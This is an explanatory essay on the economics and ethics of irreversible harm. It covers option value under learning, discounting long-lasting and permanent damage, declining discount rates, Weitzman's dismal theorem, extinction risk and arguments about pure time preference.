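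Climate change resembles the pollution example in some ways. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, show that even the simplest model of warming satisfies neither version of Epstein's condition, so economists cannot use the condition to argue that expected learning calls for more abatement. In a working-paper version, they also added uncertainty, learning and irreversibility to an existing climate model. They found that, for most parameter values, a country that expected better information about damages should cut its emissions less now than one that expected none. The expected damage from warming could still justify large cuts, because this comparison isolates the effect of learning.

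Whether the prospect of learning justifies earlier precautions also depends on people's attitudes to risk. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied this in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*. Learning makes flexibility more valuable, but it also makes the future less risky, so people have less reason to hold something back. For small risks, learning justifies earlier precautions only if prudence, the strength of the urge to save when the future is uncertain, is more than twice as large as risk aversion. In the common model with constant relative risk aversion, this requires a coefficient of risk aversion below 1, but climate economists usually assume 1 or more.

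Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, defend the irreversibility effect. They argue that the conditions of Gollier and colleagues are sufficient but not necessary, so the effect may still occur in models that fail them. They also dispute one of Epstein's counterexamples, in which a firm buys machinery before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. Under some assumptions, the prospect of learning leads the firm to buy more machinery, which looks like less caution. Narain and colleagues point out that the most flexible choice can depend on the problem. For example, a firm with spare machines can respond to a high price by hiring people.

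They accept two real exceptions but consider them probably unimportant in practice, which seems optimistic for climate policy. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the effect fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods, and in the common model above, high risk aversion and this unwillingness go together. The Ulphs' result also held for most of the parameter values they tried, so the sign of the effect needs checking in each case.

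### Irreversible costs on both sides

Precautions can be irreversible too. A government that pays for a sea wall cannot recover the money if the sea rises less than expected. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied this problem for pollutants that accumulate. While a country is still learning about the risk, it may want to emit less now in case the damage proves permanent, or to invest less in pollution control in case the equipment proves unnecessary, and each of these reasons for caution weakens the other.

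Suppose a country can spend 50 now on low-carbon power plants that it could never resell. Warming is equally likely to prove severe or mild. The plants would prevent damage of 120 if it is severe and nothing if it is mild, so building now is worth 0.5 × 120 − 50 = 10. If the country waits until it knows how severe warming will be, it spends the money only in the severe case, but some damage will have become permanent by then. If plants built late would still prevent 100, waiting is worth 0.5 × (100 − 50) = 25, so the country should wait. If they would prevent only 60, waiting is worth 5 and the country should build now. The two plans are worth the same if late plants would prevent 70, because the 50 lost to delay if warming is severe then equals the 50 wasted on early plants if it is mild.

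In a companion paper, *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996), Kolstad simulated this conflict in a model of the climate and the economy. He found no significant effect from the accumulation of greenhouse gases. One likely reason is that people can compensate for high emissions now by emitting less later. The fact that emissions can't be taken back changes today's decision only if the planner might one day want emissions below zero, or if the damage becomes permanent in the meantime. Simulations with tipping points can therefore give stronger reasons for early cuts. Kolstad's results also suggest that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one, because it commits companies to less, which is useful if warming turns out to be mild.

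Irreversible investment can be a reason to delay building a sea wall, but it can also be a reason to act early on emissions, because polluters make such investments too. Baldwin, Cai and Kuralbayeva (2019), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, model investment in infrastructure such as coal-fired power stations. An investor who cannot recover the cost of a power station has to consider climate policy over the station's whole life, so emission policy discourages new polluting plants and makes short-term emission cuts larger. While a government waits for better information, companies may build power stations that are expensive to abandon.

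All these examples assume that information arrives whatever the planner does. Fisher and Hanemann make this assumption explicit, and it suits a plant whose medical properties researchers can study in a laboratory. In other cases people learn by acting. *Optimal Learning on Climate Change* considers people who doubt that emissions cause warming and want to wait until the cause is known. Cutting emissions would help answer their question, because scientists could see whether the climate responds. Raising emissions would also produce information, but it would be irreversible. Under some conditions the sceptics should favour lower emissions than people who are already convinced. The same reasoning can also support limited development, because a planner who drained one corner of the wetland might learn what the rest is worth.

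### When better information makes collapse more likely

A planner who acts alone can always ignore a report, so information never makes that planner's prospects worse. It may do so if other people react to the report. *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (Kirk, 2026) describes situations in which more precise information raises the probability of a permanent collapse, such as a sovereign default or a revolt.

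Kirk's model has three main assumptions. The first is that collapse is permanent and nobody gains anything afterwards. The second is that people change their behaviour abruptly when their beliefs cross a threshold, and the new behaviour can cause the collapse. The third is that people draw correct conclusions from public signals, so the result does not depend on panic or misunderstanding.

For example, suppose rival militias keep a truce as long as they see at least a 50% chance that peacekeepers could protect them. They currently put the chance at 70%. If nobody inspects the peacekeepers, the truce holds. If an inspection reveals how strong the force is, there is a 30% chance that the militias learn it is weak. They would then start fighting, and the state would collapse permanently. Vague information keeps the peace because it never moves anyone's belief below 50%. Kirk concludes that when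 full transparency would lead to collapse and some secrecy would prevent it, people choosing the rules in advance would choose some secrecy.

The result depends on the starting belief. If the militias put the chance at only 40%, they will fight unless there is an inspection, which gives the truce a 40% chance of surviving. Kirk states the result for beliefs near the threshold on either side, but the example suggests that it holds only on the safe side. Kirk also applies the model to a colonial government that might provoke a revolt by extracting too much revenue. Better information could make a revolt more likely in that case, but only because the government knowingly takes the risk for the revenue.

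Kirk's model has a fairly narrow lesson for an official who hopes to learn before deciding. The usual calculation of quasi-option value assumes that the thing worth saving will still exist when the information arrives. That is reasonable for a survey of a wetland, which doesn't affect the wetland, but less so when publishing an assessment could itself damage a fragile bank, currency or ceasefire.

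### Sunstein's precautionary principle

Sunstein used option value to write a rule for regulators, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this rule, regulators should be willing to pay for an option to prevent a loss later if the loss would be irreversible and they lack information about how likely or how large it is. For climate change, that could mean paying for some emission cuts now so that a low level of warming remains achievable.

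Regulators should pay up to what an option is worth to keep it open, but no more. With the original numbers, the limit is 15 for keeping the wetland until the research is finished, however irreversible its loss would be.

Sunstein qualifies the principle by excluding trivial losses. He also notes that precautions use up resources that nobody can recover, and that they may cause irreversible harm themselves. If a government closes a forest to save a rare owl, the nearby logging town may empty out and never recover. The principle then gives regulators a reason to pay for both options, so they still have to compare them. Sunstein also thinks that option value suits climate change better than species extinction. For extinction, he thinks his second conception of irreversibility fits better, which concerns losses that people don't value on the same scale as money.

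That last distinction is useful because quasi-option value depends on ignorance. If biologists already knew exactly what a species was worth, preserving it would have no quasi-option value. Its extinction would still be permanent, and might be a terrible loss, but the reason to prevent it would have to be the size of the loss.

### Conditions for acting now or waiting

The power-plant example gives a more general test. Let C be the unrecoverable cost of protection and q the probability that the harm is severe. Acting now would prevent damage H in the severe case, and acting later would prevent only S. If the country will know the truth before the later decision, and late protection would still be worth its cost in the severe case, it should act now when

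q × (H − S) > (1 − q) × C

The left side is the expected damage that becomes irreversible during the delay. The right side is the money the country can expect to waste by acting before it knows. Irreversibility favours early action when a delay would lose much of the protection and the precaution is cheap or easy to reverse. A temporary fishing ban near a spawning ground is a good candidate, because officials can lift it if the fish turn out to be safe.

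Waiting is better when the harm can mostly be repaired later but the precaution is hard to undo. For example, a government may suspect that unequal land ownership is holding back poor families, but not know whether breaking up estates would help them. If a land tax or new schools could still close most of the gap in five years, H − S is small. Moving thousands of families onto new farms is hard to undo, so C is large. The government could run a trial in one district first, as long as the families who wait don't suffer a loss that later help cannot repair, such as children missing their schooling.

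The test changes if late protection would not be worth its cost. Waiting then means giving up on protection, so the country should act now if qH is greater than C. A species with one breeding colony left may be in this situation, because the colony could be gone before better information arrives next year.

In other cases irreversibility favours neither course. If no news will arrive before the final decision, or if no possible news would change it, quasi-option value is zero and the choice depends only on the ordinary benefits and drawbacks of acting early. For example, mediators who would send the same team to a regional war whatever their analysts reported gain nothing by waiting for the report. They should still go early if delay would lead to more deaths.

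## The arithmetic of discounting damage that lasts

The examples of option value left out discounting, and so did the first comparison of the polluted river, the unstable region and the lost species. Each causes $10 million of damage a year, the river for 20 years, the region for 60 and the species forever. At a discount rate of 3%, the present value of the damage is $149 million for the river, $277 million for the region and $333 million for the species, which makes the permanent loss only about 20% worse than 60 years of instability.

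### How much permanence adds

Suppose that damage of 1 a year begins a year from now and lasts T years. At a discount rate r, its present value is

PV = (1 − (1 + r)^−T) / r

If the damage never ends, the present value is 1/r.

| Discount rate | 20 years | 200 years | For ever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 18.0 | 86.3 | 100 |
| 3% | 14.9 | 33.2 | 33.3 |
| 7% | 10.6 | 14.3 | 14.3 |

At a 3% discount rate, making a 200-year harm permanent adds only about 0.3% to its present value. At 1% it adds 16%, and at 7% almost nothing. At 3%, half of the permanent harm's present value comes from roughly the first 23 years, and 90% from the first 78. An analyst using 3% hardly needs to know whether a forest would recover in 200 years or never, because the difference is smaller than the error in most damage estimates.

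These totals assume that the damage is the same every year. If it starts at 1 and grows at a rate h, the permanent total becomes 1/(r − h), as long as h is below r. At a discount rate of 3%, the totals are:

| Growth of damage (h) | 200 years | For ever |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 33.2 | 33.3 |
| 1% | 49.0 | 50 |
| 2% | 85.8 | 100 |
| 2.5% | 124 | 200 |
| 2.9% | 177 | 1,000 |
| 3% | 194 | No limit |

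With a growth rate h of 2.9%, a permanent harm is more than five times as bad as one that lasts 200 years. But this result is very fragile, because raising h from 2.5% to 2.9% multiplies the total for a permanent harm by five, and nobody can forecast growth over several centuries that precisely.

For harms that last more than a century or so, whether the yearly damage grows therefore often matters more than whether it ever ends. The yearly damage from losing a medicinal plant might grow with the number of people who would have used it. The damage from a war might shrink as survivors rebuild, even if some of it never disappears.

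### The Ramsey rule

So far r has been an arbitrary number. The Ramsey rule, named after the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey, breaks it into three parts:

r = δ + μg

- δ is pure time preference, which gives later wellbeing less weight only because it is later. Ramsey thought it should be zero, and people still disagree about that.
- μ describes how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If someone's consumption rises by 1%, an extra pound is worth about μ% less to them.
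- g is the yearly growth of consumption per person.

In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the UK Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) derive the rule by asking how much a society should pay today for a small benefit in t years. If consumption grows at rate g, people will then consume e^(gt) times as much as today, and an extra pound will be worth only e^(−μgt) times as much to them. Pure time preference multiplies this by e^(−δt). The combined weight is e^(−(δ + μg)t), which amounts to discounting at δ + μg.

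For example, with their suggested values of 0.5% for δ, 1.25 for μ and 1.5% for g, the rule gives 0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% = 2.375%. After a century, people would be about 4.5 times as rich. That alone would reduce the value of an extra pound to 15p, and pure time preference would reduce it further to 9p. Most of the discounting comes from the assumption that our descendants will be richer than we are.

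This assumption is least reliable for persistent inequity. Suppose a group that lost its land a century ago is still poor, and its consumption never grows. For losses to this group, g is zero and the rule gives 0.5%. A permanent loss of 1 a year then has a present value of 200, compared with 42 at 2.375%. Freeman and Groom would instead keep one discount rate for everybody and multiply benefits to poorer people by an equity weight. An analyst who uses average growth and no equity weights will undervalue lasting harm to people whose consumption has not grown.

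The discount rate also falls if the damage itself lowers growth. If a lasting conflict or a failing ecosystem reduced growth from 1.5% to zero, the rate would fall from 2.375% to 0.5%. If consumption shrank by 1% a year, the rate would be 0.5% − 1.25% = −0.75%, and a pound lost in the future would count for more than a pound lost today. Freeman and Groom accept that negative rates are possible in principle.

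But the derivation assumes a small benefit that leaves the growth path unchanged, so it doesn't hold if the damage is large enough to change g. If a disaster permanently cuts growth from 1.5% to 0.5%, adding up the lost consumption and discounting it at the old rate of 2.375% gives a loss of 61 times this year's consumption. Comparing total wellbeing on the two paths, using the same δ and μ, gives the equivalent of 183 times. The first calculation is wrong because it values each lost pound as if people were still as rich as they would have been without the disaster. If growth falls by only 0.1 percentage points, the two answers are much closer, at 11.7 and 13.4.

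Freeman and Groom therefore recommend a full analysis of wellbeing, rather than a standard discount rate, for projects that could affect the growth of the whole economy. The same reasoning applies to lasting harms on that scale, such as a climate or political catastrophe that would make everyone poorer for centuries. A single discount rate is adequate for smaller losses, such as the loss of a wetland.

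### Declining rates and the Weitzman–Gollier puzzle

Nobody knows what growth or interest rates will be in 200 years. In 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that this uncertainty is a reason to discount the distant future at a lower rate. He proposed averaging the discount factors, which are the present values of one future pound, rather than the rates.

Suppose the true rate is either 1% or 5% for ever, with equal probability. Under continuous compounding, £1 million of damage in 100 years has a present value of £368,000 at 1% and about £7,000 at 5%. The average is £187,000, which is what the damage would be worth at a single rate of about 1.7%. For damage in 300 years, the equivalent rate is about 1.2%. In general,

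R(t) = −(1/t) × ln(½e^(−0.01t) + ½e^(−0.05t))

This effective rate starts at 3% and falls towards 1%, because the high-rate possibility adds less and less to the average present value the further away the damage is. £1 million of damage in 300 years has a present value of £123 at a constant 3%, but almost £25,000 with the declining rate.

Declining rates also restore some of the importance of permanence. Damage of 1 a year forever has a present value of 100 at 1% and 20 at 5%, so the average is 60. If the damage stops after 200 years, the average is about 53, so permanence adds 13%, compared with 0.3% at a constant 3%.

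Christian Gollier, an economist in Toulouse, showed that a similar argument gives the opposite result. Suppose preventing the £1 million of damage in 100 years would cost £100,000 today. By Weitzman's reasoning, this is worth paying because the damage has a present value of £187,000. But if the government invested the £100,000 instead, it would have £272,000 after a century at 1% or £14.8 million at 5%. The average is more than £7.5 million, far more than the damage, so by Gollier's argument the government should invest the money and let the damage happen. The effective discount rate under this method is 4.3% at 100 years, and it rises towards 5% over longer periods.

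*How Should the Distant Future be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (Gollier and Weitzman, 2009) offers a solution to the Weitzman–Gollier puzzle, in which two ways of averaging over uncertain discount rates give different answers. Both methods ignore how much money is worth to people in each possible future. If investments earn 5% for a century, people will be very rich and an extra pound will mean little to them. Once both methods are adjusted for this, they give the same effective rate, which falls over time towards the lowest possible rate.

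If μ is 1, the value of an extra pound is inversely proportional to consumption. In Gollier and Weitzman's model, people in the 5% world would be about 55 times as rich after a century as people in the 1% world. An extra pound would be worth about 1/55 as much to them, so the 5% outcome gets a weight of about 2% instead of 50%. The average future value of the £100,000 then falls from more than £7.5 million to £534,000. That is less than the £1 million of damage, so prevention is worth its cost, and the effective rate is again 1.7%.

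Some economists dispute this solution. Szekeres (2017), in *Checking Gollier and Weitzman's solution of the "Weitzman-Gollier puzzle"*, put numbers into a similar model and concluded that Weitzman's method is wrong. Buchholz and Schumacher (2008), in *Discounting the Long-Distant Future*, found Weitzman's use of present values questionable, but thought that a plausible degree of risk aversion justifies declining rates anyway. Risk aversion seems the safer basis for declining rates, since the argument then depends on how much money will be worth to future people and not on a choice between two ways of averaging.

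A more practical difficulty is that the argument works only if high or low rates persist. If a new coin toss each year chose between 1% and 5%, high and low years would largely cancel out, and the effective rate would stay just below 3% at every horizon. Gollier found the same in a model of uncertain returns, where the effective rate falls if shocks persist and is constant if each year's return is independent of the last.

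British data show little persistence in growth from one year to the next. When Freeman and Groom fitted a model in which good years tend to follow good years, the discount rate fell only from 2.81% at one year to 2.79% at 300 years. They found a substantial decline only when they treated the long-run average of growth as unknown. That is reasonable over three centuries, but it makes the case for declining rates depend on a judgement about what we don't know rather than on a measured pattern.

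Another reason for declining rates is that people may accept some pure time preference within their own lives but none between generations. Freeman and Groom show how this could lead later governments to regret earlier decisions. In their example, the discount rate is 2.5% for the first 30 years and 2% afterwards. A government can buy either £100 in 40 years or £125 in 50 years, and chooses the second because its present value is slightly higher, at £39.58 against £38.67. Thirty years later, a new government restarts the same schedule from its own date. The payments are now 10 and 20 years away, so it discounts both at 2.5% and prefers the first, which is worth about £78 against £76.

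### Relative prices and limited substitutes

Economic growth makes an extra pound less valuable, but not necessarily an extra hectare of wetland. In a century, people may have more phones and cars but the same amount of wetland or less. They would then probably pay more for a hectare than we would.

Suppose the value of a scarce ecosystem service rises by 2% a year relative to other goods, and the general discount rate is 3%. The effective discount rate for the service is then about 1%. The permanent loss of a service now worth 1 a year has a present value of about 100, compared with 33 if its relative value stayed constant. This is the earlier formula 1/(r − h), with h as the annual rate at which the value rises.

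The adjustment matters most for lasting harms. A 2% yearly rise in value adds only 19% to the present value of a 20-year loss, but it triples the present value of a permanent one. So permanent damage to an ecosystem may deserve more weight than an analyst would give it at today's prices, even with an ordinary discount rate.

How fast the value rises depends on how easily people can replace the service with something else. In a standard model,

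rise in relative value = (growth of other consumption − growth of the service) / σ

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, is larger when replacement is easier. Suppose other consumption grows by 1.5% a year and the service shrinks by 0.5%, a gap of 2 percentage points. If σ is 2, the value of the service rises by 1% a year. If σ is 1, it rises by 2%, as in the example. If σ is 0.5, it rises by 4%, which is faster than the discount rate, and the present value of a permanent loss has no limit.

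A wetland can provide services with very different values of σ. A treatment plant may be able to filter water in its place, so the value of that service might rise slowly. If the wetland is the only home of a species of crane, nothing can replace that habitat. Economists know too little about σ to say how fast the value of such services will rise over centuries. The extreme case also cannot continue for ever, because people could not keep paying for a fixed amount of something whose price always grew faster than their incomes.

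An analyst can adjust either the value of the service or the discount rate, and both methods give the same present value if applied carefully. HM Treasury's *Environmental Discount Rate Review* (2021) favoured adjusting the value, on the grounds that a lower rate for the environment would account imprecisely for scarcity and a lack of substitutes. A single lower rate would treat the filtered water and the cranes alike.

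Freeman and Groom agree, but the experts they consulted worried about what would happen in practice, because governments have few official forecasts of how the values of environmental services will change. If officials have no forecast, and so apply the general discount rate and leave today's values unchanged, they are in effect assuming that people can replace anything nature provides.

### Projects that pay off in disasters

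A benefit is also worth more if it arrives when people are poor. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a pandemic that halves everyone's consumption. A stock of vaccines would be worth £100 million in the pandemic and nothing otherwise. A new road would be worth £2.04 million in normal times and nothing in the pandemic. Both have an average benefit of £2 million. But with μ at 1.25, an extra pound is worth 2.4 times as much after consumption has halved, so the vaccines are worth £4.8 million in normal-time pounds, while the road is worth £2 million.

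Economists usually express this difference as a lower discount rate for projects that work like insurance. Freeman and Groom give an example with two ten-year projects and a 2% chance of a collapse in consumption. Both projects normally bring benefits of £100 million, but in the collapse one brings £500 million and the other loses £200 million. With μ at 1, the appropriate discount rate is 2.26% for a guaranteed benefit, 1.65% for the insurance-like project and 3.01% for the other.

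The lower discount rate applies to benefits that arrive in bad times, whether or not the loss could be repaired, so preventing an irreversible harm doesn't automatically justify it. Peace mediation might qualify if war would otherwise impoverish a region and the benefits of peace would go to people who had lost most of their income. A reserve for a rare orchid might not, because rich visitors in good times may value it most.

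A sharp fall in consumption affects the value of only a few years of benefits if consumption soon recovers, as it did after Covid, but many more if recovery takes decades. Freeman and Groom therefore want estimates of how long such shocks last as well as how large and how likely they are.

### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009) took this reasoning to an extreme in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. He proved that the possibility of a very unlikely catastrophe can outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit analysis, including the discount rate, and called this result a "dismal theorem".

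The theorem assumes that people know the average growth of future consumption but not how widely it could vary around that average. They have to estimate the spread from past observations, and disasters are so rare that no finite number of observations can rule out a very wide spread. The resulting probability distribution has a "fat tail": the probability of extreme losses shrinks only slowly as the losses get larger. But the value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially as people approach starvation. For large enough losses, this value rises faster than the probability falls, so its probability-weighted average across all outcomes has no limit. Society should then be willing to give up an unlimited amount today to secure one extra unit of consumption in the future.

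Weitzman did not take the infinity literally, so he added a minimum level of consumption, below which civilisation would die, and linked it to how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. With μ at 2, valuing civilisation at 100 times yearly consumption puts the minimum at about 1% of today's consumption, and valuing it at 1,000 times puts the minimum at 0.1%. An extra pound at the minimum is worth about 10,000 times as much as a pound today in the first case and a million times as much in the second. Even a one-in-10,000 chance of falling that far would therefore add about £1 in the first case, or £100 in the second, to what society should pay today for a guaranteed pound in the future. The result depends almost entirely on the value placed on civilisation, which nobody can measure.

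Weitzman suggested a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually cause more than 10°C of warming, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". The IPCC's sixth assessment later judged that doubling carbon dioxide would very likely cause between 2°C and 5°C of warming. His figures look high by comparison, although they also included the warming from gases released by thawing soils.

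The main criticism comes from William Nordhaus, an economist who pioneered climate-economy models. He points out that an infinite expected loss requires both a fat tail and losses with no upper limit. If the worst possible loss is finite, the expected loss is also finite, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis can still be used. People also accept small risks of death when they drive or cross a road, so they don't put an infinite value on avoiding their own death.

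Weitzman anticipated this objection. He accepted that any limit on the losses would remove the infinity, but argued that the result would then depend on where the analyst set the limit. This is a fair reply, since two reasonable analysts could still reach answers that differ a hundredfold. But it supports only the conclusion that analysts should study the worst outcomes carefully and report how much their results depend on them. This is weaker than what the theorem seems to support at first, and it does not establish how much to spend.

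The theorem also has a limited range, because Weitzman excluded harms that affect only a small part of what a society has. It does not apply to the loss of one wetland or, usually, to a regional war. It is also of little help in ranking global catastrophes. If climate change, engineered pandemics and nuclear war all have unlimited expected losses, a government with one budget still has to compare their probabilities and what it can do about each.

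### Discounting for the chance of extinction

If nobody is alive in 500 years, preventing damage to people in that year achieves nothing. An analyst can allow for this by multiplying each future benefit by the probability that people will still exist to receive it. With a constant yearly extinction risk M, the probability of surviving t years is (1 − M)^t, so this adjustment adds about M to the discount rate, even if δ is zero.

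The expected total of a permanent harm depends heavily on M, the yearly risk of extinction. With no other discounting, damage of 1 a year for as long as humanity survives has an expected total of about 1/M, which is 1,000 if M is 0.1% and 100 if M is 1%.

The UK Treasury has included an allowance of 1% for catastrophes in its discount rate since 2003. Read as a yearly risk of extinction, this would imply a 63% chance that humanity dies out within a century. Freeman and Groom think the 1% overstates the risk of total collapse. They found that three of the four studies behind the figure had estimated an individual's risk of death, which is different because other people will still benefit from a flood barrier after its builders die.

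Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, work out this difference in a model with an extinction risk M, an individual risk of death m and a birth rate b. Selfish people discount for both risks, because either would stop them from enjoying the future. Someone who cares equally about all future members of their family has a yearly discount factor of

(1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b)

If births exactly replace deaths, (1 − m)(1 + b) equals 1 and only the extinction risk remains. With an individual risk of 1% and an extinction risk of 0.2%, a selfish person would discount at about 1.2%. The family-minded person would discount at 0.2%, because children can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction.

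This leads to the paradox in the title, that people who come to believe extinction is more likely discount the future more and so have less reason to invest in it, including in preventing extinction. Growiec and Prettner suggest that this helps explain why societies spend so little on reducing the risks from climate change, pandemics and advanced AI. Their argument is purely theoretical. They do not test whether people who fear extinction save less or oppose prevention, and they note that many people ignore the risk.

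They also allow one exception, for measures that people believe will reduce the extinction risk itself. This exception is important because the purpose of extinction prevention is to reduce that risk. The paradox applies most clearly to other long-term investments, such as a sea wall that protects a city for 300 years but does not make human extinction less likely.

Even so, part of the paradox remains when a measure reduces the risk. Suppose each year of human survival is worth 1, with no other discounting, and a programme can reduce this year's extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points. If the yearly risk is otherwise 0.2% for ever, the expected future is worth 500 and the programme is worth about 0.5. If the risk is 1% for ever, the future is worth 100 and the programme about 0.1. Saving humanity this year achieves less if something else will probably destroy it soon afterwards.

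Prevention is worth more if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 1% a year for a century and then falls to 0.1%, the expected future is worth about 430 and the same programme about 0.43, more than four times as much as under a permanent risk of 1%. A high risk today therefore weakens the case for prevention much less if people expect the danger to pass.

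## Moral arguments about future people and irreplaceable losses

Pure time preference gives later people less weight even if they are certain to exist, whereas an allowance for extinction does so because they may never exist. At a pure time preference rate of 1% a year, a death 500 years from now counts for less than a hundredth of a death today. Any positive rate reduces the weight of the distant years that separate a permanent harm from a long one, so whether pure time preference is morally justified matters a great deal to anyone who ranks harms by how long they last.

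### The case against pure time preference

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, called discounting future well-being "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. Most moral philosophers agree with him, usually on grounds of impartiality. The value of curing someone's headache doesn't seem to depend on what year it is. Hilary Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, counts John Broome among the many writers who treat this as a starting point rather than something to prove.

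Greaves reports two further arguments. In one, a woman called Sarah could live either in this century or in the next. Her life would go slightly better in the next, and nobody else would be affected, yet pure time preference may rank the later life as the worse outcome.

The other argument concerns the past. If the discount applies in both directions, a death in 1800 was worse than the same death would be now, which is absurd. If it applies only to the future, people can foresee regretting their own choices. Someone who discounts future pleasure by 60% a day prefers one doughnut on Tuesday to two on Wednesday, but by Wednesday will wish they had chosen the two. Greaves considers this a fairly mild inconsistency, because the person never tries to reverse the plan partway.

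In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, the philosopher Derek Parfit accepts that effects in the distant future often deserve less weight, but never just because they are distant. They may be less likely, fall on richer people, or be cheaper to compensate for. He wants analysts to judge each of these reasons separately, because none of them changes at a fixed percentage a year.

Parfit's main example is radiation that escapes from buried waste. At a discount rate of 5%, one death next year counts for as much as about 280 million deaths in 400 years. (Parfit says more than a billion, which is too high for that rate.) Doctors may find a cure for radiation sickness before then, which is a good reason to expect fewer deaths but not to give less weight to any that occur. Parfit adds that distance in space also correlates with many morally relevant facts, since our families tend to live near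 us, but nobody proposes to discount harms by a set amount for each yard of distance.

### Duties to people close to us

Most people think they may do more for their own children than for strangers. If so, perhaps a generation may do more for its children than for its remote descendants. Parfit finds this natural up to a point, but he thinks the discount on later generations' interests should level off, because the sixteenth generation is hardly more of a stranger to us than the fifteenth. He also thinks the discount should not apply to grave harms. If a government expects fallout from a nuclear test to kill several people, it would be wrong to move the test to the Indian Ocean so that the victims are foreigners.

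Mogensen (2022), in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, answers both objections and argues that discounting for kinship is most plausible for decisions that concern the whole world, such as climate policy. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, goes further and claims that closeness in time itself strengthens some duties. In Lloyd's thought experiment, a person trapped in a bunker can disarm only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other will kill 6,000 people in 70 years. Many of the people Lloyd asked would stop the first missile.

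This intuition is weak evidence for pure time preference. The story leaves 70 years in which someone might evacuate the second town, and that possibility is hard to ignore. People who choose to stop the first missile may do so because there is no time for a later remedy, which is the ordinary reason for putting irreversible harms first.

Lloyd agrees with Parfit that the discount must level off at some weight above zero. This makes a large difference to how much permanent harms count. Suppose nine tenths of the weight we give to later people fades by 2% a year and the last tenth never fades. Damage of 1 unit a year then adds up to about 63 over 200 years and 1,044 over 10,000 years. If all the weight faded at 2%, the totals would be 48 and 49. So a person can favour the next few generations quite strongly and still think permanence matters.

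### Sacrifices by the present generation

Giving all generations equal weight could require the present one to give up a great deal. Under Ramsey's rule for saving, the amount a society saves, multiplied by the wellbeing an extra pound would add, should equal the gap between its present wellbeing and the highest level it could reach. In his illustration, the highest level is 8. A family that earns £500 and spends £200 has a wellbeing of 3, and an extra pound would add about 1/60. Saving the other £300 satisfies the rule, because 300/60 = 5 = 8 − 3. Ramsey admitted that saving 60% of income was far more than anyone would normally suggest. Kenneth Arrow later calculated a savings rate of more than two thirds under different assumptions.

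Nordhaus made a similar objection to the Stern Review, a 2006 report on climate change for the British government that used a low discount rate. He imagined a "wrinkle" in the climate that would reduce consumption per person from $130,000 to $129,870 a year, starting in 2200 and lasting for ever. He calculated that the Review's method would justify cutting consumption per person today from $10,000 to $4,400 for one year to prevent it.

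Rendall (2019), in *Discounting, Climate Change, and the Ecological Fallacy*, points out that a higher discount rate does not solve this problem. If the future population were about 108,000 times as large as today's, a rate of 4% would demand much the same sacrifice, even to prevent a wrinkle that lasted one year. People object to placing a heavy burden on the poor for tiny gains to the rich, however many rich people there are. Rendall therefore suggests that we may refuse to sacrifice ourselves for people who will be much better off than us anyway, but that we should discount other costs only a little, if at all. Other writers keep equal weights and avoid extreme savings by assuming that extra money loses its value faster as people get richer.

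A limit on how much we must sacrifice for future people also gives only partial support for discounting later harms. Parfit imagines that we could prevent either a minor catastrophe soon or a major one later, with the same sacrifice. The limit gives us no reason to choose to prevent the minor one, but a discount rate might. For a government that ranks risks, such a limit can justify a smaller budget but not a lower ranking for distant harms.

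### Whether policy should follow people's preferences

In 1963 the economist Stephen Marglin wrote that a democratic government should reflect "only the preferences" of its current citizens. On his view, if they care less about the distant future, the government should too. Arthur Pigou, an earlier economist, had called the state the "trustee for unborn generations".

Parfit replies that Marglin's principle concerns what a government may do against the wishes of the majority, not whether the majority is right. If most voters wanted an aggressive war and cared nothing for the foreigners it killed, their indifference would still be wrong. Greaves adds that the evidence on how people discount their own future is irrelevant. Someone who fails to save for a pension mostly harms themselves, but leaving nuclear waste to the 25th century harms other people.

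Even Marglin's principle doesn't necessarily lead to a high discount rate. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, argues that economists should start from the preferences people actually have, which vary widely and may include views on fairness and on whether future generations count. A voter may want the government to protect a reef that she will never visit. If enough voters feel this way, following their preferences would give lasting harms a lot of weight, although the future people who would bear most of a permanent loss still have no vote.

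### Adding up an endless future

Without discounting, an endless future is hard to evaluate. Suppose every generation has a wellbeing of 1 in one future and 2 in another. The second is clearly better, but comparing totals cannot show this because both are infinite. Humanity will probably not last forever, but Ord (2025) explains in *Evaluating the Infinite* that the problem remains when we are uncertain about the risk of extinction. If the yearly extinction risk M is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and 1%, the expected length of the future, which is the average of 1/M, is infinite.

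Even if we can rank infinite futures without adding up their value, treating generations equally can't mean that their order never matters. Imagine that good and bad centuries alternate for ever, and that we could turn one bad century into a good one. This is surely an improvement. But both futures contain infinitely many good centuries and infinitely many bad ones, so we could get the improved future just by rearranging the original one. If order never mattered, the two futures would be equally good. Equal treatment has to mean something weaker, such as that swapping a finite number of generations makes no difference.

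Some theorems show that treating generations equally conflicts with other conditions on a ranking of endless futures. In 1960 Tjalling Koopmans showed that such a ranking must favour earlier wellbeing to some extent if it is complete, applies the same standard at every date, responds to changes in wellbeing and is continuous, meaning that tiny changes in wellbeing never make it jump. In 1965 Peter Diamond showed that no complete and continuous ranking can both treat generations equally and count every gain to a generation as an improvement. A complete ranking can do both if it need not be continuous, but Ord cites later proofs that any such ranking depends on the axiom of choice, a mathematical assumption that guarantees the ranking exists without providing a way to construct it.

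These results are sometimes used to defend discounting, but they don't determine how large the rate should be. Greaves quotes the economist Partha Dasgupta's observation that any positive rate, however small, would satisfy the theorems. At a rate of a billionth of a percent, a harm in 10,000 years would keep almost its full weight.

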